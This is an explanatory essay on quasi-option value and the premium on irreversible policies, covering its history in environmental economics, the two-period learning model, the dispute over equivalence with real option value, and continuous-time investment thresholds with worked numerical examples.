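# Quasi-option value and the case for a premium on irreversible policies

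## Why a choice that cannot be undone may deserve a penalty

Quasi-option value (QOV), a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to use new information later, provided nobody takes an irreversible step now. Economists developed it in the 1970s because ordinary cost-benefit analysis compared building a dam or clearing a forest with never doing so, and left out the option of waiting to learn more. When waiting has value, adopting an irreversible policy today is right only if its benefits exceed its costs by more than a small margin.

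Suppose a government can dam a river valley now or in ten years, but can never undo the dam. Engineers know fairly well what the electricity will be worth, but the value of the wild valley is much harder to judge. It depends on whether biologists find anything useful in the species of such valleys, and on how many people will want to canoe a free-flowing river a generation from now. Ten years of research and experience in similar places will settle much of this, whether or not the dam is built.

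The standard test for such a project is its net present value (NPV), which is the expected benefits of acting now rather than never, minus the expected costs, with later amounts discounted to today. The costs of the dam include the loss of the wild valley. An expected value is an average weighted by probability, so an even chance of 160 or 20 has an expected value of 90. If the discount factor β is 0.7 per decade, equivalent to a discount rate of roughly 3.6% a year, a benefit of 100 ten years from now counts as 70 today.

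Here are some invented figures for the valley, in millions and already discounted. The power figures are net of construction costs, and the two possible values of the wild valley are equally likely.

| Plan | First decade | Later, if the wild valley proves worth 160 | Later, if it proves worth 20 | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dam now | 20 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Never dam | 10 | 160 | 20 | 100 |
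| Wait, then choose | 10 | 160 (keep it wild) | 100 (dam it) | 140 |

Damming now passes the test with an NPV of 20, but it is still the wrong choice. Waiting costs 10 in the first decade and has a 50% chance of saving a valley worth 60 more than the dam.

Waiting is worth 40 more than never building the dam. If the power from the first decade were worth more and nothing else changed, damming now would become the best plan only once its NPV rose above 40. That threshold is the irreversibility premium. QOV accounts for 30 of it, because a government that waited ten years and learned nothing would decide based on the averages, build the dam then, and get 110 instead of 140. The other 10 is simple option value (SOV), the value of still being able to build later even without new information.

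### Three conditions

The part of the premium that comes from learning exists only when a choice is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and we expect to learn more about them. The valley example shows what happens when any of these conditions is missing.

If everyone already knows that the wild valley will be worth exactly 90, the government has nothing to learn by waiting. Damming now yields 120, while waiting and then building yields 110, so it should build now. The same holds if the valley may be worth 160 or 20 but no research will ever tell which. The uncertainty is as large as before, but delay does not reduce it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the intergovernmental economic organisation's guide to cost-benefit analysis, states firmly that uncertainty nobody can resolve is no reason to wait.

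Suppose the government could remove the dam after ten years at no cost, with the valley restored and the construction money refunded. Damming now would bring 20 in the first decade and an average of 130 afterwards, when the government could choose whichever use had turned out better, for an expected total of 150. Waiting would still bring 140. The government could act on what it learned in either case, so the prospect of learning more would no longer be a reason to wait.

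The prospect of learning justifies a penalty only if the news could change the decision. Suppose the wild valley might prove to be worth 95 or 85, and the dam is worth 100. Even if research settled the valley's value completely, the dam would still be the better choice. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, proves a general version of this for the gradual use of a natural resource. QOV is positive only if some possible findings would lead to more development and others would stop it. The research does not need to be likely to favour conservation. Under the conditions of his model, the prospect of better studies of rainforests is a reason to cut less of them today, even though the studies may show that the forests are less valuable than people now think.

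### Where the idea came from

When San Francisco asked in 1906 to flood the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite, the naturalist John Muir called the valley a temple, while the forester Gifford Pinchot judged that the city's need for water far outweighed the valley's beauty. The city got its reservoir. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, traces how economists, who had mostly sided with Pinchot, came to treat the wild valley as having a value of its own.

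In 1964, the economist Burton Weisbrod introduced "option value", the idea that people who may never visit a park might still pay something to keep the possibility open. John Krutilla, of the research institute Resources for the Future, took this up three years later in "Conservation Reconsidered". As Banzhaf recounts, Krutilla pointed out that a preserved place can still be developed later, but development rules out preservation for good. He added that industry is good at finding substitutes for timber or hydropower but not for a canyon, so the relative value of wild places would probably rise. In a short magazine piece, Krutilla (1967) also worried that if agencies decide each case separately and always follow the majority taste, unique places will disappear one at a time without anyone having decided to get rid of them all.

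Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, became the test case. Two groups of utilities and the Interior Department had rival plans for another large dam there. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the matter back to the Federal Power Commission, partly because the commission had hardly considered whether delaying construction might serve the public better. Krutilla then testified before the commission and modeled the choice with two younger colleagues. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) assumed that new technology would keep lowering the cost of other sources of power while demand for wilderness grew. On their figures, as Banzhaf reports them, a preservation value of between $52,000 and $147,000 in the base year was enough to make the dam the worse choice. This was only a fraction of the best estimates of the value of recreation in the canyon.

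Nobody learns anything in that model. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the planner could foresee how expected benefits would change over time, and showed that it can be right to hold back today if the planner can already see that people will later want the development undone. For Hells Canyon, this meant building the dam "at once or never", since the case for it would only get weaker. So irreversibility can matter without any learning, but an NPV that counts every future year already includes most of that effect, though it leaves out the value of information.

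*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) compared a planner who ignores the chance of learning with one who allows for it. It found that the second attaches an extra value to preservation, which Arrow and Fisher named quasi-option value. Claude Henry published two papers on the same problem that year. One had "the irreversibility effect" in its title. The other, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974), kept the older term "option value", which has confused readers ever since.

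The link with finance came later. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory but has not yet done so holds something similar, and it gives up that option when it builds. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck centred their 1994 book on investment on this idea, counting the lost option as part of the cost of investing. Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, who write in that tradition, credit Arrow, Fisher and Henry with pioneering it.

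The two literatures use slightly different measures. The OECD equates them at one point, but it also cites a proof by Christian Traeger that they are distinct. Real option value, the Dixit–Pindyck measure, is the value of the best plan when the planner can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. For the valley, this is 140 minus 120, or 20, while the QOV is 30. Both measures lead to the same decision if the planner uses them correctly, but a planner who treats the 20 as the hurdle the dam's NPV must clear will get the wrong answer.

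### What the premium is not

QOV does not depend on risk aversion. Every figure in the valley example is an expected value, and a government that cared only about averages would still wait. The premium is easy to mistake for risk aversion largely because of Weisbrod's option value, which economists eventually defined as the difference between the most that people would pay in advance to keep a park available (the "option price") and the expected value of the benefit they would get from it. Graham-Tomasi notes that research traced this difference to risk aversion, and it can be positive or negative. A cautious government might want a further adjustment for risk, which could favor either the dam or the wild valley, depending on which is riskier.

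The premium differs from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Somebody who is loss-averse about the valley would object even to a dam that could be removed without a trace in ten years, but the premium would not apply to that dam. The premium also does not inherently favour the status quo or nature. A treaty that bound the government to keep the valley wild forever would be just as irreversible as the dam, and in the example it would be worth 100, against 140 for waiting. The OECD's model also finds that waiting is better than a permanent commitment to preserve, as long as there is some chance that development will turn out to be the better use.

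The irreversibility premium is separate from the safety margin that a sensible official adds because forecasts go wrong. Dam builders may underestimate costs, and the remedy for a known bias is to correct the estimate, whether or not the project is reversible. The premium applies after that correction. In the valley example, the odds really are even and the forecast has no error, yet building now is still a mistake. Adding a general margin for error and calling it an irreversibility premium would penalise the wrong projects, since the margin would stay the same even when there was nothing left to learn.

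It would also be wrong to count QOV as another benefit of wilderness, alongside canoeing and rare plants. The OECD quotes the environmental economist Myrick Freeman and his co-authors, who describe it as "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". A planner who has already compared all the plans, including waiting, does not need to calculate it. It is useful when the procedure compares only developing now with never developing, because a penalty on the irreversible choice can then correct the comparison. Graham-Tomasi prefers to define QOV as a tax on development, set so that a planner who ignores future information makes the same choice as one who takes it into account.

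### Degrees of irreversibility

Hardly anything outside physics and extinction is completely irreversible, and the OECD allows that even extinction might one day be reversible. Farmland can grow back into forest, though with different species. Graham-Tomasi describes a measure of flexibility from the economists Jones and Ostroy, in which one position is more flexible than another if more alternatives can be reached from it for any given sum. Flexibility then depends on the cost of switching.

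For the valley, suppose the government could remove the dam after ten years at some cost, again discounted to today.

- If removal costs nothing, damming now beats waiting by 10, as before.
- At a cost of 20 the two plans are equal. The government would pay for removal only in the half of cases where the wild valley proves worth 160, so the expected bill is 10.
- Between 20 and 60 waiting is better, although the government would still remove the dam if the news favoured the valley.
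- Above 60 nobody would ever remove it, because the bill would exceed the gain. The dam might as well be permanent, even though demolition is physically possible.

This is why it makes sense to call a decision irreversible when undoing it is possible but the cost is large compared with the benefits. That cost includes the time recovery takes. If the valley needs forty years to recover, canoeists cannot enjoy it as it was during those years, and discounting reduces the present value of the benefits to those who come later.

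Spending can be as hard to reverse as damage to a landscape. Fishing boats or turbines that have only one use are worth little to anyone else once the plan changes. Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and any warming during a delay cannot be undone. Penalizing only one of these irreversibilities would bias the decision.

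### Why the question arises for decision markets

A decision market is a pair of markets that forecast an outcome, one for the case where an organisation adopts a proposal and one for the case where it rejects it. Their prices are called the adoption price and the rejection price. The organisers usually cancel the bets and return the stakes in the market whose case does not come about. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government based on decision markets. Voters would define a measure of national welfare through their representatives, and speculators would bet on which policies raise it. In *Futarchy*, Hanson says a proposal becomes law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected national welfare.

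Suppose traders in such a market are betting on the dam, know every figure in the table, and assume that if the dam is rejected, it will never be built. The adoption price then reflects a value of 120 and the rejection price a value of 100. Both forecasts are right, but the proposal to build the dam becomes law, and the country loses the 20 it would have gained by waiting. Hanson's word "clearly" leaves room for a margin between the two prices, but he gives no figure for it in his manifesto and does not make it larger for policies that are hard to reverse.

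Whether it should be larger depends on what the traders expect to happen after a rejection. If they expect the government to return to the dam in ten years and choose well, the rejection price already reflects 140, and a further penalty would count the same benefit twice.

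## The two-period model of learning before committing

The model behind the irreversibility premium has two dates. At the first, a government either carries out an irreversible project or holds off. Before the second, it learns the facts that were uncertain, and it can use them to choose again only if it held off. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives the clearest account of this model. A version appeared in a journal the next year as *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

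Learning in this model is passive, meaning it comes with time whether or not the government acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, stress the importance of this assumption. They think it suits questions such as whether a wild species has medicinal value, because researchers can study that without anyone developing its habitat. The case for waiting is weaker when people can learn about a project only by carrying it out, as when a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil.

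### Four plans and the rule that follows from them

Welfare in the first period is a₁ if the government starts the project at once and w₁ if it does not. Welfare in the second period depends on the state of the world, s, which nobody knows yet. Discounted to the first period, second-period welfare is a₂(s) if the project starts in the first period, b(s) if it starts in the second, and n(s) if it never starts. E is the probability-weighted average over all states, and max is the larger of two amounts.

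| Plan | Value today |
| --- | --- |
| Act now | A = a₁ + E[a₂(s)] |
| Wait and learn | L = w₁ + E[max(b(s), n(s))] |
| Wait without learning | W = w₁ + max(E[b(s)], E[n(s)]) |
| Never act | N = w₁ + E[n(s)] |

L and W differ only in whether the government chooses an option before or after averaging over the states. A government that will learn the state can choose the better option in each state and then average the results, while one that expects no news has to average each option over the states first and then choose a single option for all of them.

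The quantities from the valley example now have exact definitions.

- NPV = A − N, the gain from acting now rather than never.
- QOV = L − W, the gain from learning, given that the government waits.
- SOV = W − N, the gain from being able to act later, even without learning.

Acting now is right only if A is greater than L. Subtracting N from both sides turns this into A − N > L − N. The left side is NPV. The right side equals (L − W) + (W − N), which is QOV plus SOV. So the government should act now only if

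NPV > QOV + SOV.

For the valley, A is 120, L is 140, W is 110 and N is 100. The net present value (A − N) is 20, which is less than the 40 obtained by adding the quasi-option value (L − W) of 30 and the simple option value (W − N) of 10.

QOV cannot be negative in this model. A government that receives news can always ignore it and act as it would have otherwise, so the news cannot make the government worse off on average. (Mathematically, this is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of the larger amounts is at least as large as the larger of the averages.) SOV cannot be negative either, because a government that may act later is free not to.

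The economist Myrick Freeman disputed the claim about QOV in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, traced the disagreement to Freeman's calculation, which measured L − A, the net advantage of waiting over acting now, rather than QOV. L − A can be negative even when QOV is positive. If the dam produced 60 in its first decade instead of 20, damming now would be worth 160 and waiting 140, so L − A would be −20, but QOV would still be 30.

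QOV can also be calculated with a shortcut from finance. A call option gains when a price ends up high, and a put option gains when it ends up low. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows that QOV equals the value of a call or a put on the project, whichever is smaller. The call's value is the project's average gain over doing nothing in the second period, counting states in which it does worse as zero. The put's value is the average loss, counting states in which it does better as zero. Building the dam in the second period would gain 80 or lose 60 with equal chance, so the call is worth 40, the put is worth 30, and QOV is 30.

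If the project looks good on average, news helps only by preventing losses, and if it looks bad on average, news helps only by revealing gains that the government would otherwise have missed. QOV is small when either these losses or these gains are small, even if the project's payoff is otherwise very uncertain.

### A project that pays 4 or nothing

Traeger illustrates the rule with a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Doing nothing is worth zero. The payoff includes everything the project will bring from then on, so if the government waits one period, it faces the same cost and possible payoffs, all multiplied by the discount factor β.

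- Acting now is worth half of 4 minus the cost of 1. Since never acting is worth zero, NPV = 1.
- If the government waits and learns nothing, the project still looks worthwhile on average, and it goes ahead one period late. This is worth β, so SOV = β.
- If the government waits and learns, it goes ahead only when the payoff is 4. It has a 50% chance of gaining 3, one period late, which is worth 1.5β. Subtracting the β it could have had without learning leaves QOV = β/2.

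QOV and SOV add up to 1.5β, and this exceeds the NPV of 1 when β is greater than 2/3.

If β is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, the sum of an SOV of 0.9 and a QOV of 0.45, so the government should wait. If β is 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.9, and the government should act now, even though the project is irreversible, the answer will arrive next period, and half the time it will wish it had waited. Arrow and Fisher said in 1974 that acting now can be right in such cases. In their view, irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, and the planner then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs as usual.

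Another way to make the same comparison is to weigh what delay costs against what it saves. Putting off a project with an NPV of 1 for one period costs 1 − β. Learning lets the government avoid a loss of 1 in half of all cases, and because that saving comes one period later, it is worth β/2. Delay therefore costs 0.1 and saves 0.45 when β is 0.9, but costs 0.4 and saves 0.3 when β is 0.6.

Whether a β of 2/3 is low or high depends on how long the research takes. It corresponds to a discount rate of 50% per period. If the research takes a year or less, hardly any government discounts that steeply, so waiting is clearly right. If it takes ten years, the rate is about 4.1% a year, which is within the range governments use. At 3% a year, this project would be worth delaying for research that takes up to thirteen years.

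The example also assumes that the research is always right. Suppose instead that its finding is right only 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. After a favourable finding, the project is worth 0.8 × 4 − 1, or 2.2. After an unfavourable one, it is worth −0.2, and the government drops it. Waiting is now worth 1.1β, so QOV shrinks from β/2 to β/10. With β at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.99, and the government should act now, though by a narrow margin. If the research is right 75% of the time or less, QOV is zero, because even an unfavourable finding would not justify dropping the project.

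### Why QOV alone is the wrong hurdle

The easiest mistake with this theory is to approve a project whenever its NPV exceeds its QOV, which leaves out SOV. With β at 0.9, the 4-or-nothing project has an NPV of 1, a QOV of 0.45 and an SOV of 0.9. It would pass this test even though acting now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.35.

The same thing happens in Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example, which the 2015 finance paper reworks. A firm can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one widget per period forever. Widgets sell for $200 today, and from next period the price will be permanently $300 or $100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10% per period. Building now has an NPV of $600. Building next period regardless of the price is worth $545 today, and building next period only if the price has risen is worth $773. QOV is the difference between these last two values, about $227.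 This is well below the NPV of building now, yet the firm should wait because $773 exceeds $600.

The mistake is natural because the economists who invented QOV were correcting a different test. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates the Arrow–Fisher model in a form that makes this clear. In that model, land that the government develops late yields as much from then on as land it developed early, so waiting costs only the first period's benefits. Suppose that, on average, development is the better use of the land in the second period. A government that ignores learning will then develop the land now if development beats preservation in the first period by any amount at all. The right rule is to develop now only if

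first-period gain > β × (chance that preservation proves better) × (how much better it would be).

The right-hand side is QOV. Graham-Tomasi describes it as the expected present value of the loss in the states where the government would reverse its decision if it could. In the valley, the dam's first-period gain over the wild river is 10. The figures were already discounted, so QOV is half of 60, or 30. This exceeds the gain, so the government should wait, as before. Graham-Tomasi describes Henry's "irreversibility effect" as a similar reduction in the expected net benefits of development once the planner takes uncertainty and learning into account.

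QOV can serve as a tax on development, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call a "shadow tax". This tax is enough for a government that knows it can develop later but overlooks the information that will arrive by then. A government that compares developing now with never developing also overlooks the chance to develop later, so its tax must include SOV as well.

QOV alone can therefore serve as the hurdle if the analyst compares it with the gain from acting now rather than later. An analyst who starts from NPV, the gain from acting now rather than never, has to add SOV to QOV. Traeger's rule and the Arrow–Fisher rule agree whenever both apply, because NPV minus SOV is the gain from acting now rather than later.

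Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper calculates QOV for a partly hypothetical case based on a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use the plant to create a perennial crop that makes corn cheaper to supply, but only if the land where it grows stays wild. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would, up to $7 billion. Although expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation, QOV still came to $328 million. They concluded that developing the land now would be justified only if the current benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

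The word "current" is essential. On their figures, expected future benefits favour development by $2.348 billion. This is the SOV, and it is about seven times the QOV of $328 million. The NPV must exceed the sum of the two, about $2.68 billion. If an official compared the NPV with the QOV alone, development would pass even if it did $2 billion worse than preservation in the first period, a loss the government could avoid by starting later.

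QOV is the whole premium only when SOV is zero, which happens when the project would not be worth doing later without new information. If Traeger's project pays 2 instead of 4, its NPV is zero, and so is the value of carrying it out later, calculated from average payoffs. SOV is then zero, but QOV is still β/2. For a project that has an NPV well above zero and could go ahead just as well next year, SOV will usually be the larger part of the premium.

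### Real option value and the dispute over equivalence

In the notation above, real option value, the Dixit–Pindyck measure, is

max(A, L) − max(A, N).

The table compares the measures for a project that costs 1 and has a 50% chance of success, with β at 0.9. Traeger works through payoffs of 1.5, 2 and 4. The payoff of 12 adds a case in which the government should not wait.

| Payoff if it succeeds | NPV | SOV | QOV | Real option value | Best plan |
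| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| 12 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0 | Act now |

QOV and real option value are equal in the top two rows and differ below them. QOV stays at 0.45 however large the prize becomes, because the only benefit of the news is still that it saves the government from a loss of 1 with probability one half. Real option value falls as the government gives up more by waiting, and reaches zero once acting now is best.

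Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author, thought quasi-option value was the same as the option value in investment theory. He set out to prove it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000. He hoped to give environmental economists a "license" to borrow the much larger body of results on investment and financial options.

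His proof has two doubtful steps. Dixit and Pindyck subtract the value of a now-or-never choice, so the alternative to investing at once is to do nothing forever. Fisher replaced this alternative with waiting without learning, which still allows a late start. He then had

max(A, L) − max(A, W),

and reasoned that the remaining terms were identical and cancelled out, leaving L − W, which is QOV. But they cancel only if the government would wait in both cases. With a payoff of 4 and β at 0.9, L is 1.35 and beats A, which is 1, while W is only 0.9 and does not. The expression comes to 1.35 − 1, or 0.35, and QOV is 0.45.

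Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaws and proposed splitting real option value into QOV and the value of postponing the project irrespective of any news, W − A, which can be negative. In the example, W − A is −0.1, the loss from starting a good project late. Adding it to the QOV of 0.45 gives the correct real option value of 0.35. Their note was published in a journal in 2005, and Fisher replied in the same issue. The 2015 finance paper reports that he conceded the two measures are equal only in special cases.

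Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) argued in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that both sides had a point, because Fisher had tacitly assumed a government that would hold off even if it expected no news, while his critics had assumed one that would go ahead. Each claim holds in its own case, provided that Fisher's baseline is the right one for the problem. This reading is generous to Fisher, who presented the equivalence as general, but it does explain why he found the equivalence plausible. The default in a debate over wilderness is often to leave the land alone, whereas a firm studying an investment usually has a profitable project in hand.

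Traeger settled the matter with a formula that needs neither assumption:

real option value = QOV + SOV − max(NPV, 0) + max(A − L, 0).

The last term matters only when acting now is best, and it keeps the result from falling below zero. For the payoff of 12, QOV and SOV add up to 4.95 and NPV is 5, so the last term adds 0.05 to bring the result to zero. If NPV is zero or negative and SOV is zero, only QOV remains, as in the top two rows of the table.

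In Traeger's view, real option value is the simpler guide to a decision. If it is positive, the government should wait, and if it is zero, the ordinary NPV test gives the right answer. QOV and SOV take more work, but they separate what a government gains by learning from what it loses by starting late. Officials need this distinction if they can pay for faster research or are unsure whether anyone will learn anything. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* is more critical of QOV and finds only limited use for it in applied work.

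### How QOV relates to the value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much more a person gains from the best choice with news than from the best choice without it. In the two-period model, it is max(A, L) − max(A, W). Fisher wrote down this same expression when he was looking for real option value.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that QOV is distinct from the value of information and never smaller than it. This is because QOV assumes that the government waits, and a government that has already decided to wait has the most use for new information. Fisher and Hanemann set out the possible cases, and Traeger's project provides figures for them.

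- If the government would hold off with or without news, the two values are equal. With a payoff of 1.5 and β at 0.9, both are 0.225.
- If news would persuade it to wait when it would otherwise have acted, QOV is larger. With a payoff of 4 and β at 0.9, the value of information is 0.35 and QOV is 0.45.
- If it would act now in any case, the news arrives too late to be of use. With a payoff of 4 and β at 0.6, the value of information is zero, but QOV is still 0.3.

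So QOV is a poor guide to how much a government should spend on research. When β is 0.6, even 0.1 spent on a study would be wasted, because the government should start the project before the results arrive next period.

The 2015 finance paper is right that real option value can exceed QOV, but this does not refute Hanemann's bound, which limits the value of information. The paper treats the two values as the same. Suppose a project pays 2 or nothing with equal probability and costs 1 today but only 0.5 next period, with β at 0.9. Acting now and never acting are both worth zero, waiting without learning is worth 0.45, and waiting and learning is worth 0.675. Real option value is therefore 0.675, while QOV is 0.225. Hanemann's uninformed planner can still start late and collect the 0.45, so the value of information is also 0.225 and the bound holds.

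### When the project can vary in size

So far the government has had to choose between the whole project and nothing. Arrow and Fisher allowed it to develop any share of the land, but they assumed that benefits rise in proportion to the share. Under that assumption, if developing one hectare is worthwhile, so is developing all of them, and the choice is again all or nothing. In practice, the best sites are usually developed first, and each further hectare is worth less. Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions need to be modified in that case.

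Suppose a government can clear up to 100 hectares of forest. Next period, it will learn from research whether the ideal number is 78 or 20, which are equally likely. Each hectare is worth $1,000 a period less than the one before, and once the ideal number is cleared, another hectare would add nothing. At 40 hectares, one more would bring in $38,000 a period if the ideal is 78 and lose $20,000 a period if it is 20. Let β be 0.9.

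If the government does not expect to learn more, it should clear 49 hectares, the average of the two possible ideals. If it expects to learn which is right, it should stop at 40. Clearing one more hectare would then bring in $9,000 on average in the first period. If the ideal turns out to be 78, the government will clear that hectare in the second period anyway, so clearing it early makes no difference to later benefits. If the ideal turns out to be 20, the government cannot undo the clearing and loses $20,000 in the second period. The discounted expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $9,000, which equals the expected first-period gain.

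Graham-Tomasi proves the general result for cases where each additional unit of development is worth less than the last. If the government will learn the truth before the second period, it should never develop more in the first period than it would without learning, and it should develop strictly less if it might later wish it had developed less. His proof assumes that the benefits in each period depend only on the unknown facts and on how much land is developed in that period. In other models where the scale of development can vary, the prospect of learning does not always justify holding back.

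QOV as a value and QOV as a tax are now different numbers. The total value depends on how much the government develops at the start. In the forest example, learning is worth about $378,000 if the government clears nothing in the first period, but about $288,000 if it clears 40 hectares. The shadow tax is $9,000 a hectare. Graham-Tomasi reports that Hanemann, in an earlier draft, concluded from this difference that the concept was not well defined. Graham-Tomasi instead kept both ideas under separate names, "quasi-option value" for the total and "quasi-option tax" for the charge on each additional unit. A government deciding how much forest to clear needs the tax, because it can't work out where to stop from the $378,000 total.

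## How large the premium is when uncertainty never fully resolves

In the two-period model, all the information arrives on one date, and after that there is no reason to wait. In practice, estimates of a policy's value keep changing, so a government that waited until there was nothing left to learn would never act. It has to decide how high the estimated value must be before it adopts the policy.

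McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated the premium for a simple case. Their working paper was published as a journal article in 1986, and its model later became the basic model in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. The paper opens with a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. If the government builds today, the canal's future benefits have a present value of V. The cost, I, includes construction and the recreation lost in the park, and none of it is recoverable. The government knows V today, but V will keep changing at random, and the government can build on any date.

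V follows a geometric Brownian motion, a kind of random walk that finance theorists often use to model share prices. The percentage change in V over a year does not depend on earlier changes, and its standard deviation, the volatility σ, is the same every year. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the stock market at 20%.

### The threshold for acting

The government should act once V reaches

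V* = [k/(k − 1)] × I.

The number k, which is greater than 1, determines the discount on a payment due only when V first rises to a given level. A dollar due when V first doubles is worth (1/2)ᵏ dollars today, and a dollar due when V first triples is worth (1/3)ᵏ dollars.

Suppose k is 2, and V and I are both 100, so building today would gain nothing. If the government plans to build when V reaches 150, it will gain 50, which is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22, today. If it waits for 200, it will gain 100, which is worth 25 today. Waiting for 300 would gain 200, but V would take longer to get there and might never do so, so that plan is worth only about 22 today. The best trigger is 200, twice the cost. Once V reaches 150, building immediately would gain 50, but the plan to wait for 200 would be worth more, about 56.

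Three inputs determine k:

k = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

- The interest rate, r, is the rate at which the government discounts the future.
- The payout forgone, δ, is what a year of waiting costs in lost benefits, as a share of V. It equals r minus the expected growth rate of V. If a year's delay simply moves all the costs and benefits back by a year, V has no expected growth and δ equals r.
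- The volatility, σ, measures how much news about V arrives each year.

When r and δ are both 4% and volatility is 10%, k is 3.4 and the government should wait until benefits are 1.4 times the cost. That threshold rises to 2.0 times the cost at 20% volatility (k = 2) and 3.7 times at 40% (k = 1.4). The premium is the threshold benefit minus the cost, V* − I, and it includes both quasi-option value and simple option value.

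The next table keeps the interest rate at 4% and changes the payout forgone. The entries are thresholds as multiples of the cost.

| Payout forgone | No volatility | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% | Volatility 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 16% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If delay is expensive, the premium is small unless V is very volatile. In the top row, V is expected to grow 2% a year, so the government should wait until benefits are twice the cost even if it will learn nothing. If delay cost nothing, the threshold would be infinite.

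The effect of the interest rate r depends on whether δ changes with it. If both rise from 4% to 8%, the threshold at 20% volatility falls from 2.0 to 1.6 times the cost, because delay forgoes more benefits. If r rises alone, the threshold rises to 2.8, because putting off the cost saves more. McDonald and Siegel consider the first case more sensible for investment, and it is also the natural one for a policy whose value has no expected growth.

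A government that waits for the threshold may never act. If a project's value V has no expected growth, there is a 50% chance that it will ever double. At a 4% discount rate and 20% volatility, the rule requires V to reach twice the project's cost, so a government that starts with a project worth exactly its cost has a 50% chance of never building it.

### Why only bad news counts

McDonald and Siegel explain that volatility makes the option to wait valuable because someone who waits benefits from large rises in V and is no worse off after a large fall than after a small one, since they need not build in either case. But someone who has already built also benefits from large rises, so the advantage of waiting over acting comes from avoiding the falls. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in 1983. For a given average outcome, only news that would make a government regret having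 acted is a reason to wait.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives the example of a $2 billion policy that would permanently stop emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage a year while it lasts, and 2% of the pollutant decays each year. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so its NPV is $0.5 billion. In ten years, the government will learn whether the annual damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, with equal odds of each. The policy would not be worth its cost if the damage were $10.

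Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, because the government spends the money ten years later or not at all. It also allows an expected $1.243 billion of extra damage. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million.

Pindyck then widens the range to $0 or $40, which leaves the average at $20. The advantage of waiting rises to $506 million, and all of the increase comes from the lower figure. If the damage proves high, the government will adopt the policy in ten years, so waiting costs it only the damage done in the meantime, which is the same as under the narrower range. If the damage proves to be zero, a government that acted at once has spent $2 billion to prevent damage that would have ended in ten years anyway. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle" because the news that matters is that pollution is harmless.

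### When the damage is also irreversible

In Pindyck's model, the government's spending on the policy is irreversible, which favors waiting, but so is the pollution that builds up during a delay, which favors acting now. When he halves the pollution's decay rate to 1% and returns to the range of $10 to $30, acting now becomes better than waiting by $162 million.

This result is weaker evidence for a separate effect of irreversible damage than it looks. A pollutant that lasts longer also does more damage in total, which raises the policy's NPV from $0.5 billion to $1 billion. If the annual damage per ton fell just enough to keep the NPV at $0.5 billion, waiting would again be better by $87 million. In this version, lasting damage affects whether to wait only through the NPV, because each ton does the same harm however much pollution is already there.

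Pindyck also lets the government reverse the policy after ten years and recover part of the cost. With the range at $10 to $30 a ton, the government would not reverse it unless it could recover at least 62.5% of the cost, because even at $10 a ton the renewed pollution would do more harm than the refund was worth. Acting now and waiting are equally good when about 75% is recoverable, and at 90% acting now is better by $98 million.

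In another version, the government chooses how much to cut, and each additional ton costs more than the last. If it acts now, it will cut about 108,000 tons a year. If it waits, it will cut only 4,000 tons if the damage proves low but 212,500 if the damage proves high, and waiting is better by $68 million. But the model allows only one cut, a restriction Pindyck defends by arguing that adopting or changing a policy has large political costs, which are also sunk. If the government could cut in two steps at the same cost per ton, Pindyck's figures imply that it should cut about 56,000 tons now and decide on the rest in ten years.

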